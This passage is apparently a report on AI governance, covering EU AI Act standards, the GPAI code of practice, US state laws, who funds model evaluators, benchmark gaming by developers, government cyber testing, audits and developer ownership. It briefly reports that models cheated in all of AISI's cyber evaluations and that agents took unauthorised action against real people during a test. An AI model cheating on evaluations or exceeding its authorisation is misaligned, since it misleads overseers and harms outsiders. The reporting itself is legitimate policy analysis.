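The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, took more than three years:

- May 2023: the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI, which includes systems used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure.
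- October 2025: JTC 21 sent a draft of EN 18286 to national bodies for enquiry.
- April 2026: the German comment period ended. DIN (2026) sold copies of the draft from €149.80.
- June 2026: CEN and CENELEC approved the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.
- October 2026: the Commission's reference to it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

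EN 18286 had no legal effect until October 2026, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) said in July that the standard "changes everything". It covers only Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. A company that follows it still has to show separately that its system is accurate, secure and under human oversight.

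JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard, as large American technology companies wanted, but the European Commission ruled it unsuitable. ISO/IEC 42001 deals mainly with risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The JTC 21 chair also told Corporate Europe Observatory that the international standard covers organisations and their processes, while the Act covers products. The dispute delayed work on the quality management standard by more than a year.

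CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. To speed up the work, they decided in October 2025 to let the most delayed AI standards skip the final vote if they passed the enquiry. A year later, EN 18286 was still the only AI standard the Commission had cited, and the rest were in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updates.

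The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and its text lists the late standards as one of the reasons (European Union, 2026). Rules for uses such as hiring were delayed by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery by 12 months, from August 2027 to August 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models.

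### Why frontier models have a code instead

EU lawmakers added general-purpose models to the AI Act late in its negotiation, and developers' duties began in August 2025. Standards would have taken too long, so the Act lets developers use a code of practice until harmonised standards exist. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for these models.

The European Commission appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. Developers had their own workshops with the experts, which Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access. The final code was published in July 2025.

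The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed by early 2026, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of a Wikipedia article.

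Developers that don't sign the code must still obey the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they have to demonstrate compliance by other means, while signatories benefit from "increased trust". Signing makes it easier to deal with regulators, but the code, unlike a harmonised standard, gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

The safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is about 94 times that threshold, while the Swiss model Apertus falls below it.

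A signatory to the code must write a safety and security framework that explains how it will assess risks and which levels of risk it will accept. For each model, it must consider at least these four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, adds safeguards and protects the weights from theft. It then sends the Commission a report that justifies releasing the model. The code also generally requires outside evaluators, but a developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

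Under the code, the developer sets its own acceptable level of risk, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001. Unlike that standard, the code requires evidence about a particular model and gives a regulator the chance to reject it.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the chapter also requires a developer to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and checking that it is effective. The people responsible must get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Anthropic's prospectus left it unclear who decides on a dangerous release. The code requires the company to describe its division of responsibility in its framework, but doesn't require it to give its board a veto.

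On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers, demand documents, test models itself or through appointed experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or remove it from the EU market, and it can fine a developer that refuses to cooperate. These powers cover developers that did not sign the code, including Meta. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, the same deadline as for the training-data summaries.

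### California, New York and Washington

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose the most direct safety duties on frontier developers. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

| | EU code's safety chapter | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | Those using more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties limited to those with revenue above $500 million | Similar to California |
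| Start date | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

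At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the EU's maximum fine would be about $2 billion. California's would be about eight minutes of revenue.

SB 53 requires developers to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. It does not require them to use particular standards or to follow the ones they choose to any set degree. A developer could cite NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and a report from the Frontier Model Forum, which developers run. It would still have to keep the promises in its own framework, and the state's attorney general enforces them.

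Texas law gives standards a clearer legal effect. Under an AI law in force since January 2026, a company accused of a violation can defend itself by showing that it substantially complied with NIST's guidance for generative AI or a similar recognised framework. The company still has to prove that it complied, whereas the EU presumption would put the burden of proof on the regulator.

Large customers can also make a voluntary standard necessary for their suppliers. Microsoft requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from some suppliers of sensitive AI systems. In December 2025 the White House told federal agencies that their contracts for language models must require truthful and ideologically neutral answers. No standards committee had agreed on a way to measure neutrality, so agencies and suppliers have to decide in each contract what evidence is enough.

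President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI separately. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify states whose laws it considered too burdensome. Those states could lose some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so the federal government would need a court ruling or an act of Congress to block them.

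If Congress replaced the state laws with a national one, NIST would be an obvious choice to write the technical details. An agency under the president's control would then decide those details, instead of a private committee.

### Who writes the European standards

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing each other's identities or employers. Corporate Europe Observatory tried to reconstruct the list by searching LinkedIn for people who said they were members or whom other members had named. It found a few more people through conference profiles and similar pages.

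The study found 143 people. Corporations employed 54 and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society organisations. The study did not confirm everyone's membership, and some members don't mention the committee online. Company employees may also be more likely to advertise their work on LinkedIn, although the study reported no reason to expect a bias.

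The Commission told the group that JTC 21 had more than 200 experts. If it had exactly 200 and all 143 people really were members, corporations and consultancies would hold between 39% and 68% of the places, depending on who the other 57 members were. The study therefore can't establish that industry had a majority.

JTC 21's inclusiveness group launched a survey in March 2025. The Commission reported that it found civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. This seems to contradict Corporate Europe Observatory's study, but the two counts could be consistent if the survey treated self-employed consultants as independent. The industry share in the study falls to 38% if its 24 consultants are not counted as industry. The Commission did not give the number of responses or say how the survey classified consultants, who don't have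 to reveal their clients.

More than half of the corporate representatives in the study worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American ones, which is roughly as many people as civil society had. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee. The study named nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, perhaps because JTC 21 was working on high-risk systems rather than frontier models.

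Counting members may understate the influence of large companies. National bodies hold the votes, and industry had more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch committees that Corporate Europe Observatory examined. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although a delegation's leader must follow its national committee's agreed position. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make similar arguments at a meeting and later finding out that "they all have the same line manager".

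Companies can also influence the first draft. More than a third of JTC 21's planned standards closely resembled international ones. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven international standards, and six of those standards had an editor from a company. Other members can object to a draft, but they need time to read it and propose something better.

### Is this industry capture?

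Critics argue that companies are deciding the meaning of a law meant to restrain them. The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Shaw think well-resourced companies can shape standards to suit their commercial interests, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. For politically disputed digital products, they want the Commission to lead the work and issue "common specifications" instead. The AI Act allows common specifications if the standards are late or inadequate, but the Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to issue them.

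The Commission replied that standards need technical knowledge from the companies that build AI, and that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude those companies from JTC 21 if applied there. The need for this knowledge is a strong argument for consulting developers, especially on frontier models, because outsiders often can't see how a model was trained or which safeguards failed in testing. It is a weaker argument for letting companies fill national delegations, because knowing how to test a hiring system doesn't qualify an engineer to decide how much discrimination the public should accept.

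Secrecy is even harder to justify, because a company can share its knowledge just as well if the public knows whom its experts work for. The Commission said that disclosing working documents could harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, since they sell the finished standards. That might justify keeping drafts private, but it doesn't justify withholding the names of consultants' clients.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigated a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory and found no maladministration by the European Commission (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews standards before approving them, but urged it to press the standards bodies to be more open.

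The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 supports her view of the review. Large companies wanted the international standard, but the Commission rejected it. The organisation for small businesses leads the working group that wrote its replacement, and the consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the start. Industry evidently doesn't control every result. Its stronger advantages are that it can afford to attend meetings for years, it often supplies the first draft, and companies don't have to follow the new rules while the committee argues.

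The EU may face the same question over frontier models. The Commission chose academics to lead the drafting of the current code. If it asks CEN and CENELEC to replace the code with a harmonised standard, developers' employees could help write the standard, and complying with it would give developers a presumption of conformity. The Commission could require in its request that experts disclose their employers and clients.

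## Who builds and pays for model tests

Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the EU's code of practice sets a score that a model must reach. Developers, customers and regulators rely instead on tests written by companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes. Some of these organisations take money from the developers whose models they test, and most need the developers' cooperation.

### How a benchmark becomes a target

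The people who write a benchmark decide which abilities count. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, uses answers that software can check, such as a single large number, so a model gets no credit for an elegant proof. Such questions are expensive to write. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem would take a researcher in the relevant field several hours to solve. Developers can afford this work and have a use for the results.

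A test's maker usually publishes a few questions and hides the rest, because crawlers would copy public ones into training data. But to test a commercial model, an evaluator normally sends the hidden questions to computers that the model's developer owns or rents. The developer doesn't get the answers, but it could save the questions and pay experts to solve them unless a contract forbids it.

Developers report test scores when they release a model. They choose how many attempts the model gets, which tools it has and how much compute it can use. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising the compute limit changes a model's measured ability, so two testers can honestly report different scores for the same model.

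Journalists, customers and investors then compare the scores. The Decoder noted that benchmark results help attract investment even though they can be hard to translate into real-world performance. A developer that wants a higher score can order similar tasks from a supplier such as Mercor, or pick whichever near-finished version of its model does best on the test. Training on such tasks may be harmless, since a model that practises hard mathematics may get better at it. The score is misleading if the model has seen the answers or has improved only at what the test rewards.

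### FrontierMath and OpenAI

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, when the best models solved about 2% of its problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch AI did not disclose until then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It could see all the questions and all the solutions except those to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing as a holdout set. Epoch AI can test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions. Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI as the funder. It asked before the benchmark was announced in November and got an answer shortly before the o3 announcement.

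The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know. Most believed only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI gave a fuller account in January 2025, after the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the arrangement. In a reply to the post, Epoch AI said OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal.

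Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it without a test on the holdout set, 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have. If a model did much better on the other 250 problems, that would suggest it had trained on their solutions. But with only 50 holdout problems, the test can reliably detect only a large difference. For a model that solves half of all problems, chance alone typically moves the score by about 7 percentage points on the 50 problems and 3 points on the other 250, so the two scores would have to differ by about 15 points to be convincing evidence. OpenAI also receives the holdout questions, so it could work out the answers itself.

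In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems, so customers couldn't expect the advertised result from the product they bought. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because OpenAI had tested a different version and had probably allowed it more compute.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. The benchmark's page now lists OpenAI as a supporter. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the problems.

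In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. The next month it released a new version of 338 problems, after addressing errors in 42% of them. Before the correction, a model could solve a problem and get no credit because the official answer was wrong. Unlike its competitors, OpenAI could have found such errors by reading the solutions.

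### Twenty-seven variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, started at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores. If one model scores *d* points more than another, the chance that a voter prefers it is about:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 11 points means winning 51.6%.

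Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. The team found that developers could test unreleased models under false names, see the scores and publish only the best. In a sample collected between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from universities.

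Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if the variants are equally good, because each score includes some luck. If the luck follows a normal distribution, a single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations above its true level. The best of 27 has a 46% chance, and its score is on average almost exactly two standard deviations above that level.

For evenly matched models, one standard deviation is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. The table shows how much a developer could expect to gain from luck alone.

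| Votes per variant | One standard deviation | Expected gain from the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 3 points | 7 points |

These gains win a model few extra votes, but they can change its rank. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

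The operators rejected much of the study. In Arena's *Our response*, they said the two scores were within the normal margin of error. That is correct, but this margin is also why picking the higher score helps. They estimated that the best of 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points the calculation above would give. They also said the gain disappears as new votes come in after release.

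Singh and colleagues had suggested much larger gains, of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena replied that these numbers came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. Arena's argument is stronger, at least on gains from luck.

Arena's reply is weaker when variants really differ, because new votes won't remove a real advantage with voters. A developer can use private tests to find out what voters like, such as long, cheerful answers, and then release a variant that does more of it. Arena considers this useful feedback. Its usefulness depends on whether Arena's voters want the same things as the model's users.

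In April 2025 Meta promoted the second-place Arena score of an "experimental" version of Llama 4. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to please voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The version people could download later ranked 32nd.

Private tests also give developers data. Singh and colleagues raised their share of Arena's prompts from 5.9% to 19.4% by entering three variants instead of one. When they then trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, it won 49.9% of its comparisons on a related benchmark, up from 23.5% with no Arena data. Arena pointed out that this benchmark has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

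Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those from private tests, but Arena has not done so. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, any developer can still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw them. Arena now labels a tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release, and keeps a public list of retired models. A developer can't stop a test of a model that is already public. The rules are the same for every developer, but a university can't afford to train 27 variants as Meta can.

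### Who pays the evaluators

The table compares nine evaluators. The last five rows describe the position in early 2026.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Are developers customers? | Who can hold back results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK government | No, but they provide access | Full access terms not public |
| CAISI | US government | No, but they provide access | Full access terms not public |
| METR | Donors, and a contract with the EU's AI Office | No, but they provide access and free use of models | Developers, for confidential evidence in a 2026 report |
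| Epoch AI | Mainly the charitable funder Coefficient Giving | Yes, for some projects | Epoch AI decides, but OpenAI controls access to FrontierMath questions |
| Artificial Analysis | Investors, subscribers and clients | Yes | The company for public rankings, usually the client for private tests |
| Arena | Investors and clients | Yes | Developers, for unreleased models |
| Scale AI | Clients, and Meta as a 49% owner | Yes | The company for public rankings, usually the client for private tests |
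| Gray Swan | Investors and clients | Yes | The company for public results, usually the client for private tests |
| MLCommons | Member companies and grants | Yes, as members | Companies can withdraw entries from its hardware speed tests before publication |

Commercial evaluators have the most obvious conflict of interest, because a developer that dislikes its public ranking can take its private business elsewhere. They also have a reason to be accurate, since customers won't pay for rankings they distrust. Personal connections can also create conflicts. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, co-founded Gray Swan, which tests OpenAI's models.

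Charitable money can create a less direct conflict of interest. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $48 million in donations from Coefficient Giving since 2022, about 96% of the total value of donations with stated amounts. Coefficient Giving's main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Epoch AI also holds AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio and has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It says it seeks full editorial independence when it takes on such work.

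METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, accepts no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies. This computing is valuable because an evaluator that can't run long tests may underestimate a model's abilities.

METR's access also comes with conditions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning for a report on the risk of agents causing harm inside the companies. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the confidential evidence that METR published. The access gave METR evidence it couldn't have obtained from public models, but readers can't tell what the companies removed.

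### Testing by governments

CAISI signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may give it versions with fewer safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The announcement did not mention Meta.

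These tests are voluntary. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40, including tests of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The companies had some reason to cooperate. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the agreements came a day after reports that the Trump administration might require clearance for new models.

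Government evaluators don't need developers' fees, but they answer to politicians. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A developer could also stop offering early access after an embarrassing result, unless the law requires it to cooperate.

AISI's work on OpenAI's models shows how a government test can be relevant to a developer's own risk rating. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and rated its cyber abilities "Critical", a rating it had never given a model before. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

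AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier AISI networks had contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but this one didn't. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure what they could do without them. The results below come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

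| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The older model's failure makes this more convincing, because it shows that the network wasn't easy for every recent model. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which suggests that it would succeed on this network at least 78% of the time. But the test used only one network, nobody was defending it, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The test therefore supports the second part of OpenAI's definition better than the first, which concerns many real systems.

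The timing of AISI's paper shows the limits of its role. AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on 1 December, three months after GPT-6 Astra's release and about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's. It had tested the newer model before release, but OpenAI decided the model's rating and whether to release it. AISI and OpenAI also agreed that the models were dangerous, and a disagreement would be a harder test of AISI's influence. If OpenAI considered a model safe and AISI did not, AISI could publish its view but could not stop the release.

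### Auditors and agreed methods

An evaluator measures what a model does, while an auditor uses an agreed procedure to check a company's claims against its records. METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

Accreditation means that a recognised body has checked the auditor's own competence and independence. It already exists for auditors who certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. For auditors of frontier models, it is still at the proposal stage:

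- California's SB 53 at one point included yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before passing it in 2025.
- Another California bill, SB 813, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, which would then have gained some protection from lawsuits. It stalled in 2025.
- The UK government published a plan in September 2025 to develop professional standards for people who check AI systems, as a step towards certifying them.
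- In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit led by OpenAI's former policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four levels of audit. They range from short checks of a particular system to continuous checks designed to catch a developer that is trying to deceive the auditor.

Work on common testing methods is further along. An international network of government institutes, which includes AISI, met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue its work on agreeing good practice. In October, AISI published its own view of the most urgent technical practices for developers. Auditors would have little to certify until evaluators agree on basic questions, such as how much compute to allow and what counts as cheating. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

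Accreditation would also have to cover an evaluator's own security, because an evaluator that runs a dangerous model without safeguards can cause the harm it is trying to measure. During a routine AISI cyber test in 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

Who pays an auditor may matter as much as the auditor's qualifications. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and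 the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

A similar fund for AI would be cheap for developers. A levy of 0.1% on OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 would raise $50 million. Finding enough auditors to assign would be harder, because few organisations can test a frontier model and many of those already work for the developers.

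## Whether ownership changes how developers behave

Anthropic has given a trust, and OpenAI a foundation, the power to choose directors. If that power matters in practice, the two companies should behave differently from Google or Meta when safety costs money.

Anthropic argues that a trust with no financial interest in the company lets directors put safety ahead of profit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on their safety practices, makes a similar case for legal commitments such as public benefit corporation (PBC) status. Sceptics reply that a company that needs tens of billions of dollars will serve whoever can provide the money. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 article in the Harvard Law Review, argues that a developer can't do without its investors and employees, and that they pull it towards profit whatever its charter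 requires. The experts who graded companies for the index concluded that safety can't rest on self-governance and needs external checks, with minimum standards that hold under competitive pressure.

### Two sets of scores

For the safety index, seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblower protections. They used evidence from before 3 June 2026, including survey answers from five of the companies. The institute converted the letter grades into numbers, from 0 for an F to 4 for an A, and averaged them across six areas.

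*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they had published each of 100 pieces of information about their main model, with one point for each. Twelve of the points concern where the training data came from, and the last column below shows the share of those twelve that each developer earned.

| Ownership | Developer | Safety score, 2026 | Transparency score, 2025 | Data sources |
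|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and founders | Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 | 25% |
| Nonprofit-controlled | OpenAI | 2.28 | 35 | 8% |
| Listed parent company | Google | 2.01 | 41 | 33% |
| Listed parent company | Meta | 1.32 | 31 | 33% |
| Founder-controlled, private until June 2026 | xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.65 | 14 | 0% |
| Chinese, listed | Z.ai | 0.88 | – | – |
| Chinese, listed | Alibaba | 0.87 | 26 | 17% |
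| Chinese, private | DeepSeek | 0.47 | 32 | 17% |
| French, private | Mistral | 0.33 | 18 | 0% |

Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest safety scores. If ownership made no difference and every ranking of the nine companies were equally likely, these two would take the top two places one time in 36. Among the five American companies alone, they would do so one time in ten, so luck is a reasonable explanation there. OpenAI's lead over Google is 0.27 points, which is smaller than Google's 0.69-point lead over Meta, although Google and Meta are both listed companies whose founders control the vote.

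The transparency scores are even less related to ownership. Google scored higher than OpenAI, and the highest score in the index's history, 95, went to IBM, an ordinary listed corporation. Wan and colleagues suggest that IBM's business customers want to know what is in a model before they build on it. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that also serve consumers. IBM also had less to keep secret, because its model cost only about $10 million to build.

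Training data is a good test of whether a company's mission leads it to be open even when openness could hurt it, because disclosure could help copyright owners sue. In the index, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI earned any of the five points for describing the size and contents of its data. The average company earned 15% of those points and 31% of the points for data sources. OpenAI disclosed less about its sources than Google, Meta or either of the two Chinese companies.

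The average transparency score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Part of the latest fall comes from a harder test and a different group of companies, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. But some developers did become more secretive. OpenAI, for example, stopped naming the company that supplied its compute. These are the scores of the four frontier developers that appeared in all three years:

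| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

A developer's conduct can evidently change a great deal while its ownership stays the same. Meta went from the most to the least transparent of the four while Mark Zuckerberg controlled it, but its safety ranking rose from sixth in December 2025 to fourth in July 2026. Over the same months, xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the safety ranking, also with no change in who controlled it.

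### Why the comparison is weak

Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of ownership from that of their other differences. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety, and then designed the Trust. The same convictions could explain both the Trust and their safety research, and they might have done the same research at an ordinary corporation.

The safety index is also partly circular, because a company's legal structure is one of the things it grades. With the whole governance area excluded, the other letter grades average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google. The order stays the same, but Anthropic's lead over Google shrinks by about a quarter.

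Companies score higher on both indices for publishing information. Ten of the safety index's indicators concern information sharing, including whether the company answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims, and that it can't assess how well they protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this. A careful but secretive developer would therefore score badly. In the transparency index, companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those whose reports the researchers had to compile.

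Chinese developers are particularly hard to compare. None of the three in the safety index has published a safety framework like those of American developers, but all three must satisfy Chinese regulators before offering a model to the public. Their low scores may reflect where they operate as much as who owns them.

### Larger samples from other industries

Thousands of American companies have become PBCs or benefit corporations, the equivalent form in many states. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), by the law professor J. Haskell Murray, found that fewer than a tenth of early benefit corporations had published the annual reports their states required. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, requires only a statement to shareholders every two years.

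Investors don't seem to regard the public benefit corporation (PBC) form as much of a restraint. *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), by Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon, counted nearly 300 PBCs that raised venture capital between 2013 and 2019. These companies raised more than $2.5 billion, much of it from ordinary profit-seeking funds.

A controlling owner can also quietly drop a company's benefit corporation status. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI was still claiming that status in court a year after giving it up.

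Studies of nonprofit ownership give more support to the idea that legal form matters. Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues (2009) reviewed 82 studies of nursing homes. All statistically significant comparisons favoured nonprofit homes in 40 of the studies and for-profit homes in only three. Families can't easily judge the quality of care, just as customers can't easily judge the safety of a developer's models. But a nonprofit nursing home has no shareholders, while OpenAI and Anthropic both have shareholders who expect large returns.

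The OpenAI Foundation more closely resembles the Danish foundations that control companies such as Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen studied more than 100 such companies and found that they performed better financially when the foundation's leadership was more separate from the company's. The study measured profits rather than loyalty to a mission, but it is another reason to worry that OpenAI's foundation and company have nearly identical boards.

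These studies suggest that public benefit corporation status does little by itself to change how developers behave, but that an owner without a profit motive can influence their behavior if it acts independently.

### Promises to pause

Several developers once promised to stop training or releasing models if their safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a voluntary system weakening before governments had created a lasting alternative.

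In the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause even if competitors did not with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. One of the index's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

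Developers can defend the change, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three wanted competitors, including those in China, to stop at the same time. This condition also suits companies with huge compute bills, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from strategy and how much from financial pressure.

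Four companies with different owners made much the same change, so competition seems to explain it better than legal form does. Anthropic's earlier policy required its board to approve revisions after consulting the Trust, so the trustees should have had a chance to object. There is no public evidence that they objected, or that the OpenAI Foundation resisted OpenAI's revision.

### Releases held back

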